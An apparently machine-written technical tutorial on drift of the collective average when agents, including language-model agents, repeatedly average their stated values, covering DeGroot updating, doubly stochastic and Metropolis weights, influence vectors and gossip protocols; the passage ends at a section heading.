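# Drift of the collective average in populations of AI agents that repeatedly average their stated values

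## What is being averaged, and what counts as drift

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how members of a group change their views by listening to one another. In its simplest models, each member, or agent, holds a single number, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly it agrees with a statement. The agents state their numbers, read those of their neighbours (the agents whose messages reach them), revise their own, and repeat. Social psychologists and statisticians built these models to describe people. Researchers now run the same procedure with language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read the messages and write the replies.

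Such groups often reach agreement, but not always at their starting average. A group that starts with an average of 50 might settle on 50, 65, or 80. Anyone who uses the final answer as a summary of the members' initial views needs to know how far the average moved.

### The DeGroot update

The standard rule is repeated weighted averaging. In each round every agent replaces its number with a weighted average of the numbers it reads, usually including its own. Write xᵢ(t) for the number that agent i states in round t, and wᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i puts on agent j. With n agents, the rule is

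xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

or, for all the agents at once,

x(t+1) = Wx(t).

Here x(t) is the column of all n numbers, and W, the weight matrix, is the table whose row i lists agent i's weights. No weight is negative and every row sums to one, which makes W "row-stochastic". Each new number is therefore a weighted average that lies between the lowest and highest numbers the agent read. If wᵢⱼ is zero, agent i either doesn't hear agent j or ignores it. If wᵢᵢ is one, agent i never changes its number. In the basic model the weights stay the same in every round.

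The rule is older than its usual name suggests. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace it to the social psychologist John French, who published a special case in 1956. In French's version, each agent takes the plain mean of all the opinions shown to it. French mainly wanted to measure social power, an individual's ability to steer the group's final opinion. He gave conditions for agreement without proving them, and the graph theorist Frank Harary later corrected the conditions and supplied the proofs.

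The statistician Morris DeGroot arrived at the general version in 1974 while working on a different problem, in which a panel of experts with different probability distributions over the outcomes of an experiment want to agree on one. An earlier method required solving an optimisation problem for the whole panel. In DeGroot's procedure, each expert repeatedly averages the distributions of the colleagues they trust, using any row-stochastic weights they like, and nobody has to know what the entire panel thinks. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) also credits Lehrer with finding the same rule independently. According to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), DeGroot's contribution was to apply standard results about Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on the present state) to a social setting.

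### Two agents at 80 and 20

The collective average is the unweighted mean of all agents' stated values in a given round. Each agent counts once, however many listeners it has. Consensus means that all agents report the same value. Drift is a change in the collective average from its starting level.

In the mathematics, consensus is usually a limit that the agents approach but don't quite reach. Experimenters therefore need a cut-off, which can be loose. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, counted a simulated group as agreeing once the standard deviation of its members' values fell below 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

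Suppose agent A is at 80 and agent B is at 20, so the collective average is 50. If each moves halfway toward the other, both reach 50 after one round and stay there, so the average does not change. If only B moves halfway each round, B is at 50 after one round and the average is 65. After two rounds, B is at 65 and the average is 72.5. B keeps halving the remaining gap, so the average approaches 80.

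Both versions follow the DeGroot update and end in consensus, but the second has a drift of 30 points because the columns of its W do not each sum to one. When both agents move, A and B each receive a total weight of one (½ from each agent). When only B moves, A receives 1½ and B receives ½. A row-stochastic matrix whose columns also sum to one is called "doubly stochastic", and this property preserves the average when the weights are fixed.

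### One round, a whole run, and many runs

A change in the average can be measured within a single round or from start to finish. In the one-sided example, the average changes by 15 points within the first round and by 30 from start to finish. A rise of 5 points followed by a fall of 5 gives a start-to-finish change of zero, while small steps in one direction add up. Dhayalkar works out the simplest case, in which every step shifts the average by the same amount b. After T steps the average has moved by Tb, unless it has already reached the end of the scale. A shift of half a point per round is easy to miss, but over thirty rounds it comes to 15 points.

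Measurements of single exchanges can also fail to predict where a group will go. Dhayalkar told eight open-weight models that they had already taken a position, showed them a peer's position, then swapped the two positions and checked whether the pair's average changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on false claims, the average fell slightly, by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. But groups of twelve such agents drifted upward and finished at 0.73. One likely reason is that the single-exchange figure averages over an even grid of positions, four wordings of the message and fifteen false claims, whereas the groups discussed only two of those claims in one wording.

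The direction of the shift also matters. Mistral-7B's exchanges raised the pair's average by 0.050 on true claims and lowered it by 0.084 on false ones. These shifts nearly cancel when all the claims are pooled, although the mean absolute shift was 0.10.

A process can preserve the average in expectation even if the average changes in each run. Suppose a coin toss decides, in each round, which of A and B moves halfway. After one round the collective average is either 65 or 35, but its mean over many repetitions is 50. The collective average is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Any single run will still drift and end somewhere between 20 and 80. One run can't confirm or refute a claim that a process preserves the average in expectation, because the claim is about many runs.

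The terminology varies. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses terms from physics to split the movement of a group's mean into an expected part, called drift, and a random part, called diffusion. The coin-toss process has no drift in this sense.

Some experiments compare groups with each other at the end instead of comparing the end with the start. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tracks average ratings over the rounds of a simulated discussion, but its main measure is the gap in the last round between groups that used a language model and groups that did not. Since all groups have the same expected ratings in the first round, the gap is a reasonable estimate of the extra movement caused by the language model. It does not include movement that both kinds of group share, so it would be zero if both went from 50 to 70.

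### Three causes

When only B moves, the cause is unequal influence, which can arise even if no agent is stubborn. In one of French's examples, three agents stand in a line, and each repeatedly takes the plain mean of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The middle agent has more influence because both outer agents hear it but not each other. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that the middle agent's starting opinion makes up 3/7 of the final consensus and each outer agent's makes up 2/7. If the agents start at 20, 80 and 20, their average is initially 40, but they reach a consensus of about 46.

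Random error covers misreadings with no preferred direction, randomness in a language model's replies, and chance in which agent speaks to which. It moves the average up or down in a single run but does not change the expected average.

The remaining cause is prior pull, a model's tendency to move toward a value of its own, whatever values its neighbours state. One sign of it is that a group moves outside the range of its starting values, which averaging alone cannot cause. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, saw this in some models on a medical diagnosis task, where confidence in the correct disease rose above any agent's starting level.

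Any of these can move an average from 50 to 65, and a single record of the averages isn't enough to tell which one did. Repeating the run helps, because random error changes direction from one repetition to the next. Unequal influence changes direction if the agents swap starting values. If only B moves, and A starts at 20 and B at 80 instead of the reverse, the average falls to 20 rather than rising to 80. A strong enough prior pull moves the average toward the same value every time. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, uses this as the basis for a test, starting groups at different averages and checking whether the final average follows the starting one.

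### A steady average is not the same as a right answer, or an agreed one

Whether drift is a fault depends on the starting average, which may be badly wrong. Dhayalkar ran twelve Qwen2.5-3B agents on a false claim, then replayed the same encounters with DeGroot averaging in place of the models. The agents lowered their confidence in the claim, while the averaging rule pushed confidence back up toward the starting mean. Preserving the starting average would therefore have kept the group closer to a false belief.

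Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* treats agreement and learning the truth as separate questions, and points out that once a DeGroot group agrees, either everyone has learned the truth or no one has. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), language models debated questions with fixed answers in groups of three. When a group began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous, it ended on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, and that answer was sometimes wrong.

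A steady average does not imply that the agents agree. If A and B ignore each other, they stay at 80 and 20, and the average stays at 50. If each adopts the other's number in every round, they swap places forever, and the average is still 50. If A and B never move but a third agent listens to both, Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the third agent settles midway between them, at 50. If it starts at 50, nothing changes. If it starts at 20, the collective average drifts from 40 to 50, while A and B remain 60 apart. Drift and disagreement therefore need separate measurements.

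### How text becomes a number

So far we have assumed that each agent holds a number. Language models produce text, so someone has to decide how to convert that text into a number.

The most direct way to measure an agent's opinion is to ask for it. Yang's agents report an opinion from 0 to 100, and their neighbours read the same figure that the experimenter records. However, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that when models rate their own agreement on a scale, the ratings bunch toward the midpoint. Its system instead asks each agent for a one-sentence verdict. Software compares that sentence with five reference sentences ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, converts the similarities into probabilities, and uses the expected value as the rating.

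Dhayalkar averages all possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the answer the model writes. If the model gives "70" and "80" a probability of one half each, the average is 75. Dhayalkar then divides the average by 99 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated readings of the same stored conversation agree to within 0.005. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

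Questionnaires base the measurement on many questions. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), agents with assigned personas answer a 16-item scale of security behaviour, among other instruments. The published scoring rules reverse the scores of items worded in the opposite direction and average the scores within each of four subscales.

When agents talk freely, a second model often scores their messages. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had twenty agents exchange text for 80 rounds while a separate model gave each message a whole-number score from −3 (against) to 3 (for). To reduce random scoring error, they took each agent's mean score over the last ten rounds as its final opinion, but this does not correct a consistent bias in the scoring model.

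How far can such scores be trusted? The published checks vary a good deal:

- In *DEBATE* (2025), a manual check of a model's labels, including its six-point stance labels, found about 90 per cent agreement.
- In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the stance scores of two model judges correlated at 0.923 over 16,076 answers, though a few results changed with the choice of judge.
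- In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the mean score of three model judges correlated at only 0.626 with human ratings. The sample was 100 responses from the condition on which the judges agreed least.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and people. Correlation is also not quite the right check for drift, because two sets of scores can correlate almost perfectly while one is ten points higher than the other.

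A constant error of that kind is fairly harmless because it cancels when the starting average is subtracted from the final one. An error that pulls every rating halfway to the midpoint is worse because it shrinks a measured drift of 10 points to 5, but it can't create the appearance of drift where there is none. An error that varies unevenly with the value is more serious still because it can. Suppose a scorer rates 80 and 20 correctly but rates 50 as 40. If A and B start at 80 and 20 and meet at 50, their true average doesn't change, but the recorded average falls from 50 to 40.

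A change in the kind of text being scored can also shift the measured values. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) score a post by its similarity to a text in favour of a proposition minus its similarity to a text against it. Until an agent has posted, they score the prompt that assigned its stance. An agent's starting value can therefore come from a one-line instruction and its later values from full posts, and some of the early movement may reflect that switch. They caution that the pull toward a fixed opinion in their fitted model may partly reflect the stance measure.

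Misreading can cause real drift when agents act on it, because it changes what they believe. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) store each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. The model turns that number into a comment and converts other agents' comments back into numbers, which the listeners use to update their opinions. With twenty easily persuaded agents and a starting average of 0.50, groups using GPT-5.4 ended at 0.50 because exaggerations in both directions largely cancelled. Groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and those using Llama 4 Scout at 0.01, because their errors were biased in one direction and accumulated over the rounds. Akbar and colleagues also asked every agent for a separate rating from 0 to 100 that no other agent saw. Those ratings tracked the stored numbers closely,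 with correlations of about 0.98 to 0.99, so the agents could report their own positions well enough, and the distortion arose when opinions passed between agents as text.

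## Fixed weights: the exact condition for keeping the average

Take French's line of three agents again, with A in the middle and B and C at the ends. They start at 90, 50 and 10, so the collective average is 50. Equal weight on oneself and every neighbour produces this weight matrix:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
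| Agent C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 4/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

After one round the agents are at 50, 70 and 50, and the average is 56.67. It then falls to 55.56 and settles at 55.71. The average drifts by almost six points even though every link runs both ways. The reason is in the bottom row of the table.

### What the column sums do in one round

Write cⱼ for the sum of column j, which is the total weight that agent j receives from everyone, itself included. Adding up the DeGroot update over all agents gives

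Σᵢ xᵢ(t+1) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ(t).

If every cⱼ equals one, the right-hand side is the sum of the old values, so the average stays the same. *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects* (Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof in one line of matrix algebra.

Conversely, suppose the average stays the same for every set of starting values. If agent j starts at 1 and all the others at 0, the values sum to 1 before the round and to cⱼ after it, so cⱼ must be 1. The same argument applies to every agent.

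The converse requires the average to stay the same for every possible set of starting values, because some sets keep their average even when the matrix is not doubly stochastic. For example, if A starts at 50, B at 90 and C at 10, the average stays at 50 in every round, even though the column sums are 4/3, 5/6 and 5/6. One run with a steady average is therefore not evidence that the weights are doubly stochastic.

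### Where the agents end up

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) gives the standard conditions for agreement, which are separate from the condition for keeping the average. The network should be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of listening leads from every agent to every other. In such a network, the values settle from every starting point if and only if the network is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops of listening have no common divisor greater than one. An agent that puts some weight on itself forms a loop of length one, so one such agent is enough to make the network aperiodic.

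Agents can also reach consensus without giving any weight to their own values. One of Golub and Jackson's examples has three agents, here called P, Q and R. P listens equally to Q and R, Q listens only to P, and R listens only to Q. They reach consensus because their loops have lengths two and three, which have no common factor greater than one. Two agents that keep swapping values have only loops of even length, so they never agree unless they started out agreeing.

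When the values do settle, they all settle at

πᵀx(0) = π₁x₁(0) + π₂x₂(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0),

where the influence vector π holds each agent's share and the shares sum to one. Golub and Jackson find π with a simple observation: letting the group run for one round first can't change where it ends. So πᵀWx(0) must equal πᵀx(0) for every start, which means πᵀW = πᵀ. For a single agent j, this reads

πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + π₂w₂ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ.

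An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener puts on the agent. Having many listeners helps, but Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, points out that one link from a very influential listener can be enough to make an agent influential.

For A, B and C, this equation gives the shares already stated for French's line, π = (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), so the consensus is (3×90 + 2×50 + 2×10)/7 = 55.71. The values after one round, 50, 70 and 50, have the same weighted average, 55.71. This holds in every round and for any such group, because πᵀW = πᵀ. Each group therefore preserves some weighted average exactly, and the plain average drifts when it differs from the preserved one.

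The agents' final value equals their starting average when every share is 1/n. Substituting 1/n for each share in the equation for πⱼ gives cⱼ = 1, so equal shares solve it exactly when every column sums to one. Since a strongly connected network has only one solution, the agents reach their starting average from every start if and only if W is doubly stochastic, as Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis conclude in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*. With fixed weights, the condition that guarantees the agents end at their starting average is therefore the same one that guarantees the average is kept in each round.

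Double stochasticity also rules out one-way influence, such as an agent that others listen to but that listens to no one else. Any group of k agents assigns a total weight of k and, under this condition, also receives k. The weight that members put on each other counts equally in both totals, so the weight they put on outsiders must equal the weight outsiders put on them.

### Drift as a covariance

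Subtracting the starting average from the consensus gives the size of the drift:

drift = Σᵢ πᵢxᵢ(0) − (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(0) = (1/n) Σᵢ (nπᵢ − 1)xᵢ(0).

The quantity nπᵢ is agent i's influence as a multiple of an equal share. Its mean across the agents is one, so the last expression is the covariance between nπᵢ and xᵢ(0), with n rather than n − 1 as the divisor.

In the example, the multiples are 9/7, 6/7 and 6/7, and the starting values differ from their mean by 40, 0 and −40. The covariance is (2/7×40 + 1/7×40)/3 = 5.71, which matches the drift. If A and C swap starting values, the drift becomes −5.71.

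Unequal influence therefore moves the final average only if the influential agents also start higher or lower than the rest. When A starts at 50 and B and C start at 90 and 10, influence and starting value are uncorrelated, so the drift is zero. Assigning the values 90, 50 and 10 to the three agents at random makes the drift equally likely to be 5.71, zero or −5.71, so its expected value is zero.

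A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which limits the drift. Here the standard deviation is 0.202 for the influence multiples and 32.7 for the starting values, so with these weights, no set of starting values with that spread can produce more than 6.6 points of drift.

The formula also works before the agents agree. After t rounds, the column sums of Wᵗ, the t-th power of W, replace nπᵢ. For t = 1, the column sums are 4/3, 5/6 and 5/6, and the covariance is 6.67, which is the size of the first jump. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, write the final average as an influence-weighted sum of starting values even for processes that end in disagreement.

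The average can change along the way even if it ends where it started. The P, Q and R network has π = (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). If its agents start at 90, 10 and 50, the average goes from 50 to 43.33, then 56.67, then 46.67, and eventually returns to 50.

### Why mutual links are not enough

Two-way links don't by themselves make a group fair, because a link can carry different weights in each direction. For example, B might give A half of its weight, while A gives B only a third.

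When agents split their attention equally over mutual links, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, counting itself. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show that agent i's influence is πᵢ = dᵢ/D, where dᵢ is this number and D is its sum over all agents. Each listener i gives agent j a weight of 1/dᵢ, and multiplying this by i's influence gives 1/D. Agent j has dⱼ listeners, so their contributions add up to dⱼ/D, which matches the formula. Equal splitting therefore keeps the average only if all agents have the same number of neighbours.

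Symmetric weights preserve the average. If wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair, each column has the same entries as the matching row, so it also sums to one. On the links between A, B and C, only symmetric weights work. B's row and column each contain B's self-weight and one other entry, so those other entries must be equal for both sums to be one. The same is true for C.

Agents in a ring can keep their average even if no two of them listen to each other. Suppose A averages its value with B's, B with C's, and C with A's. Each agent's value receives a total weight of one, half from the agent itself and half from the agent that listens to it. The values 90, 50 and 10 become 70, 30 and 50, and the average is still 50.

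Self-weights can spoil a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Tian and colleagues separate how much an agent listens to others at all, 1 − wᵢᵢ, from how it divides that attention. They then compute each agent's centrality, which is the influence it would have if the division of attention were all that mattered. Its actual influence is proportional to

centrality of i / (1 − wᵢᵢ).

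Suppose A, B and C all hear each other and divide their outside attention equally, so their centralities are equal. If A has a self-weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.5, their influence is in the ratio 1/0.2 to 1/0.5 to 1/0.5, or 5:2:2. They start at 90, 50 and 10, which average 50, and agree on 63.33, so A's higher self-weight alone causes a drift of 13.33 points.

We can use the same ratio to equalize influence. In the original network, A has twice the centrality of B or C because both of them listen to it, so making A twice as open to others as they are makes their influence equal.

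### Building weights that keep the average

**Metropolis weights** do this using local information. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, give the rule as

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max{dᵢ, dⱼ})

for each linked pair, where d now counts neighbours without the agent itself. Whatever remains of an agent's total weight of one goes to its own value. Since the maximum is the same from either end of a link, the weights are symmetric. Two neighbours need to tell each other only how many neighbours they have.

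A has two neighbours, and B and C have one each, so both links get a weight of 1/3. A still takes the plain mean of all three values, but B and C now give their own values a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

| Round | Values with equal weights | Average | Values with Metropolis weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 50, 10 | 50 | 90, 50, 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 50, 70, 50 | 56.67 | 50, 63.33, 36.67 | 50 |
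| 2 | 56.67, 60, 50 | 55.56 | 50, 58.89, 41.11 | 50 |
| 3 | 55.56, 58.33, 53.33 | 55.74 | 50, 55.93, 44.07 | 50 |
| Limit | all 55.71 | 55.71 | all 50 | 50 |

**Laplacian weights** put the same weight ε on every link. In matrix form W = I − εL, where I is the identity matrix and L, the graph Laplacian, has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for each link. An agent's update is then

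xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)),

with the sum running over its neighbours. On each link, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so the total can't change. Chen and colleagues require ε to be positive and below 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Someone therefore has to know a bound on Δ for the whole network. In the example ε must be below 1/2, and choosing 1/3 reproduces the Metropolis weights.

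The agents also need the same ε. *On the convergence of weighted-average consensus* (2013) shows that agents moving at different rates converge to a weighted average. When links are mutual, an agent that moves half as fast as the others has twice the influence of each of the others.

**Balanced directed graphs** extend the Laplacian method to one-way links. A directed network is balanced if each agent's total weight on others equals the total weight that others put on it. *Average Consensus on General Strongly Connected Digraphs* (2012) recounts that averaging with I − εL reaches the plain average if and only if the network is strongly connected and balanced. *Exploiting the Superposition Property of Wireless Communication For Average Consensus Problems* (2018) uses the same fact for agents that communicate by radio, where balance makes the matrix doubly stochastic, so the limit is the plain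 average.

Agents can sometimes find balanced weights themselves. *Distributed Formation of Balanced and Bistochastic Weighted Diagraphs in Multi-Agent Systems* (2012) proposes two procedures in which each agent repeatedly adjusts the weights on its own outgoing links. One leads to a balanced network and the other approaches a doubly stochastic one.

Balance alone doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist on the given links. *Distributed strategies for generating weight-balanced and doubly stochastic digraphs* (2009) gives an example of a network that agents can balance, but where doubly stochastic weights would force one link's weight to zero. P, Q and R have the same problem. R listens only to Q, so it must put a weight of one on Q. That is all the weight Q can receive, so P's weight on Q would have to be zero. Self-weights solve this. If P puts 1/4 on Q, 1/4 on R and 1/2 on itself,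 Q puts 1/2 on P and 1/2 on itself, and R puts 1/4 on Q and 3/4 on itself, then every row and column sums to one.

Someone who can't change the weights can still correct the inputs. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis divide each agent's starting value by nπᵢ before the averaging begins. A, B and C then start at 70, 58.33 and 11.67 instead of 90, 50 and 10, and averaging with the original unequal weights brings them to 50. This requires computing π in advance.

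Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis also give a version for equal splitting over mutual links that needs no central computation. Each agent runs the averaging twice, once starting from xᵢ(0)/dᵢ and once from 1/dᵢ, and divides the first result by the second. As before, dᵢ counts the agent itself. In the example, the two runs converge to 150/7 and 3/7, whose ratio is 50. Chen and colleagues describe a related method for directed networks, called ratio consensus or push-sum, in which the columns of the weight matrix sum to one but the rows need not. The 2012 method for general strongly connected networks instead gives each agent an additional "surplus" variable, which removes the need for balance.

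All these methods assume that agents apply the weights a designer chooses, which is a much stronger assumption for language-model agents than for sensors.

### What the second-largest eigenvalue controls

An eigenvalue of W is a number λ such that applying W to some pattern of values multiplies the whole pattern by λ. The pattern in which all agents agree has eigenvalue one, because averaging equal values changes nothing. The other patterns are forms of disagreement, and their eigenvalues must all be smaller than one in absolute value for the agents to reach consensus from any starting values. The largest of these in absolute value, commonly called the second-largest eigenvalue, belongs to the disagreement that shrinks most slowly and sets the long-run speed of convergence.

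With equal weights, the eigenvalues in the example are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The difference between B and C starts at 40 and is multiplied by 1/2 each round. The collective average's deviation from its final level of 55.71 is multiplied by −1/6 each round, so the average overshoots to 56.67 and then drops to 55.56. By round two, the average is within 0.2 points of its final level, while B and C are still 10 points apart.

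With Metropolis weights, the eigenvalues are 1, 2/3 and 0, and the gap between B and C takes twelve rounds to shrink a hundredfold, compared with seven for the equal weights, which cause drift. Keeping the average doesn't always mean slower convergence, though. Laplacian weights with ε = 1/2 keep the average and match the speed of equal weights, because their second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value is 1/2. This ε is exactly at Chen and colleagues' bound, which is sufficient but not always necessary. *Fast linear iterations for distributed averaging* (Xiao and Boyd, 2004) shows that finding the fastest symmetric weights for a given network is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

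The end point depends on π, the left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue one, and the eigenvalues alone don't determine it. The eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0 both when all three agents take the plain mean and when all three copy A, but after one round everyone is at 50 in the first case and at 90 in the second. If each agent in the original example moves only half as far per round, the second-largest eigenvalue rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the group still ends at 55.71.

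Chen and colleagues combine the two requirements into an exact test for average consensus: every row and column of the weight matrix must sum to one, and every eigenvalue other than the first must be below one in absolute value. The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, and its weights can even be negative, though the DeGroot model doesn't allow negative weights.

The shape of the network strongly affects how quickly agents converge. Golub and Jackson note that convergence is slow when agents form groups that listen mostly to their own members and have few links to other groups. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show that when links are mutual and each agent splits its weight equally among them, the number of rounds needed can grow as fast as the cube of the number of agents. In a slowly converging network, an experiment that stops after ten or twenty rounds may record only a small part of the eventual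 drift.

### Weights that change from round to round

If the weights change from round to round, the values after T rounds are W(T−1)…W(1)W(0)x(0), and a final average equal to the initial one no longer means that every round kept the average.

When each matrix in the sequence is doubly stochastic, the average never moves, because the column argument applies to each round separately. Nedić and colleagues prove that the agents also converge to the exact starting average if every agent always keeps some weight on itself, no positive weight falls below a fixed minimum η, and the links that appear within some fixed number of rounds together form a strongly connected network. The agents need not be connected in any single round. The sum of squared distances from the average never increases, and it shrinks by a constant factor in at most order n²/η rounds when that fixed number of rounds is held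 constant.

To return to the starting average after T rounds, only the product of the matrices has to be doubly stochastic. Suppose A first takes the mean of all three values while B and C stay put, and then B and C copy A. The values go from 90, 50 and 10 to 50, 50 and 10, then to 50, 50 and 50. Neither matrix is doubly stochastic, and the average dips to 36.67 after the first round, but the product gives each agent a share of exactly one third. If B and C copy A first instead, everyone ends at 90. *Scheduling for Finite Time Consensus*, by Ko and Shi, studies the related problem of choosing which links to use in each round, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching the exact average in finitely many rounds.

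Matrices that are doubly stochastic only in expectation, as in the coin toss between two agents, keep the average only in expectation.

### Large populations without equal influence

A large network is unlikely to give every agent exactly equal influence. Golub and Jackson study a weaker goal, that the consensus be accurate. In their model, each agent starts at the true value μ plus an independent error with mean zero. They call a sequence of networks "wise" if the agents' final values converge in probability to μ as the population grows.

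"Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds" shows that the consensus converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest share in π, the vector of agents' weights in the consensus, tends to zero. The variance of the consensus is Σᵢ πᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of agent i's error. Because the shares sum to one, this variance can't exceed the largest share multiplied by the largest error variance. Conversely, if some agent keeps a fixed share however large the group becomes, its error continues to affect the consensus. When links are mutual and each agent splits its weight equally among its neighbors, accuracy fails only if some agent's degree remains a non-vanishing fraction of the sum of all degrees.

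Small weights can still give an agent a large influence. In Golub and Jackson's star network, every follower divides its weight between itself and a central agent, and the centre divides its weight between itself and the followers. If each follower puts 1 per cent of its weight on the centre, and the centre puts 1 per cent on the followers combined, the centre's influence is one half, whatever the size of the population. The centre's influence depends on how much weight each follower puts on it relative to the total weight it puts on the followers.

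This influence takes time to build up. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) examines groups that stop after one or a few rounds, where the largest column average replaces the largest influence. After one round in a very large star, the central agent's starting value makes up only about 1 per cent of the collective average.

Another of their examples is a chain in which each agent puts 3/4 of its weight on the agent before it and 1/4 on the agent after it. The two end agents, which each lack one neighbor, put that neighbor's share on themselves. Every column sums to one except the first, which sums to 1.5, and the last, which sums to 0.5. In a chain of 100 agents with values between 0 and 100, the average can't move by more than half a point in any round. Yet the first agent ends up with about two thirds of the total influence, so the average can drift very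 far over many rounds even though nearly every column sums to one.

Golub and Jackson give two structural conditions that together ensure accuracy. Small groups must not receive far more weight from outside than they give back, and they must not confine their attention to a narrow part of the population. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Golub reports that nobody has found sharp conditions that are also easy to interpret. The result assumes that everyone follows the averaging rule. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) looks for a similarly simple rule that stays accurate when some agents deviate, and proposes a family of approximations to DeGroot averaging.

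A population can be accurate in this sense and still move away from its starting average. Suppose half of the agents each have 1.5 times an equal share of influence and the other half each have 0.5 times. As the population grows, every individual share tends to zero, so Golub and Jackson's condition holds. But if the more influential half starts at 80 and the other half at 20, the group moves from an average of 50 to a consensus of 65, however many agents there are. Their theorem excludes this case because it requires all starting values to have the same mean.

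The plain average is not always the best estimate either. Tian and colleagues show that the consensus has the smallest possible variance when each agent's influence is proportional to its accuracy (the inverse of its error variance). The 3:2:2 split among A, B and C would be ideal if B and C had equal error variances and A's were two thirds as large. Equalising their influence would then make the group's answer slightly less reliable.

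## Random, one-sided and noisy exchanges

In the groups described so far, every agent revises its value in every round. In a gossip protocol, a few agents exchange values at each step, usually with randomly chosen partners, while the rest keep theirs. Engineers developed many of these protocols for wireless sensors that must average their readings without a central computer. Whether a gossip protocol preserves the group's average depends mainly on whether both sides of an exchange revise their values.

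### Both agents move

In pairwise gossip, two neighbours meet and both move to the midpoint of their values. One value rises by as much as the other falls, so the group's average stays the same. According to *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Average Consensus in Finite Time using Random Gossip* (2021), the agents approach the exact starting average as long as the network is connected and all linked pairs keep meeting often enough. The order of the meetings affects only how quickly the agents converge.

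The two agents don't have to go all the way to the midpoint. Fagnani and Zampieri's *Asymmetric Randomized Gossip Algorithms for Consensus* describes a version in which each agent moves a fraction q of the way toward the other. The two moves are equal and opposite, so the sum of their values still doesn't change.

To keep the average unchanged, both agents must use the values they held before the meeting, which is easy to get wrong when agents take turns. Suppose A is at 80 and B is at 20. If B moves to 50 before replying, A hears 50 instead of 20 and moves to 65. The average rises from 50 to 57.5.

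### Only the listener moves

In one-sided gossip, agent j speaks, agent i listens, and only i moves:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − q)xᵢ(t) + qxⱼ(t).

The collective average changes by q(xⱼ − xᵢ)/n, so it moves whenever agents i and j disagree. In *On the mean square error of randomized averaging algorithms*, Frasca and Hendrickx (2011) show that these changes cancel in expectation exactly when each column of the expected weight matrix sums to one. The average is then a martingale. In one-sided gossip, this condition means that each agent speaks as often as it listens.

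Recall the coin toss that picks whether A, at 80, or B, at 20, moves halfway. The first move shifts the average by 15 points, up or down, and halves the gap between the agents. The next shifts it by 7.5, then 3.75, and so on. The tosses are independent, so the variances add up:

15² + 7.5² + 3.75² + … = 225 × 4/3 = 300.

The expected final value is 50, and the standard deviation is √300, or about 17.3 points. The final value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 80, because a sum of terms with random signs, each half the size of the one before, is uniformly distributed. Half of all runs therefore end more than 15 points from the starting average.

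Smaller steps reduce the error. If the chosen agent moves a tenth of the way, the standard deviation falls to 6.9 points, but agreement takes much longer. If it moves the whole way, it copies the other agent, and both end at 80 or both end at 20.

If the coin is not fair, the expected final value changes. Suppose B moves in two thirds of the rounds and A in one third, so A speaks twice as often as B. In the expected weight matrix, A gives B a weight of 1/6 and B gives A a weight of 1/3, so A has two thirds of the influence and the expected final value is now 60. An agent that speaks more often gains influence, as if it had been given more weight, even if every listener treats all speakers alike.

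### How the error shrinks in larger groups

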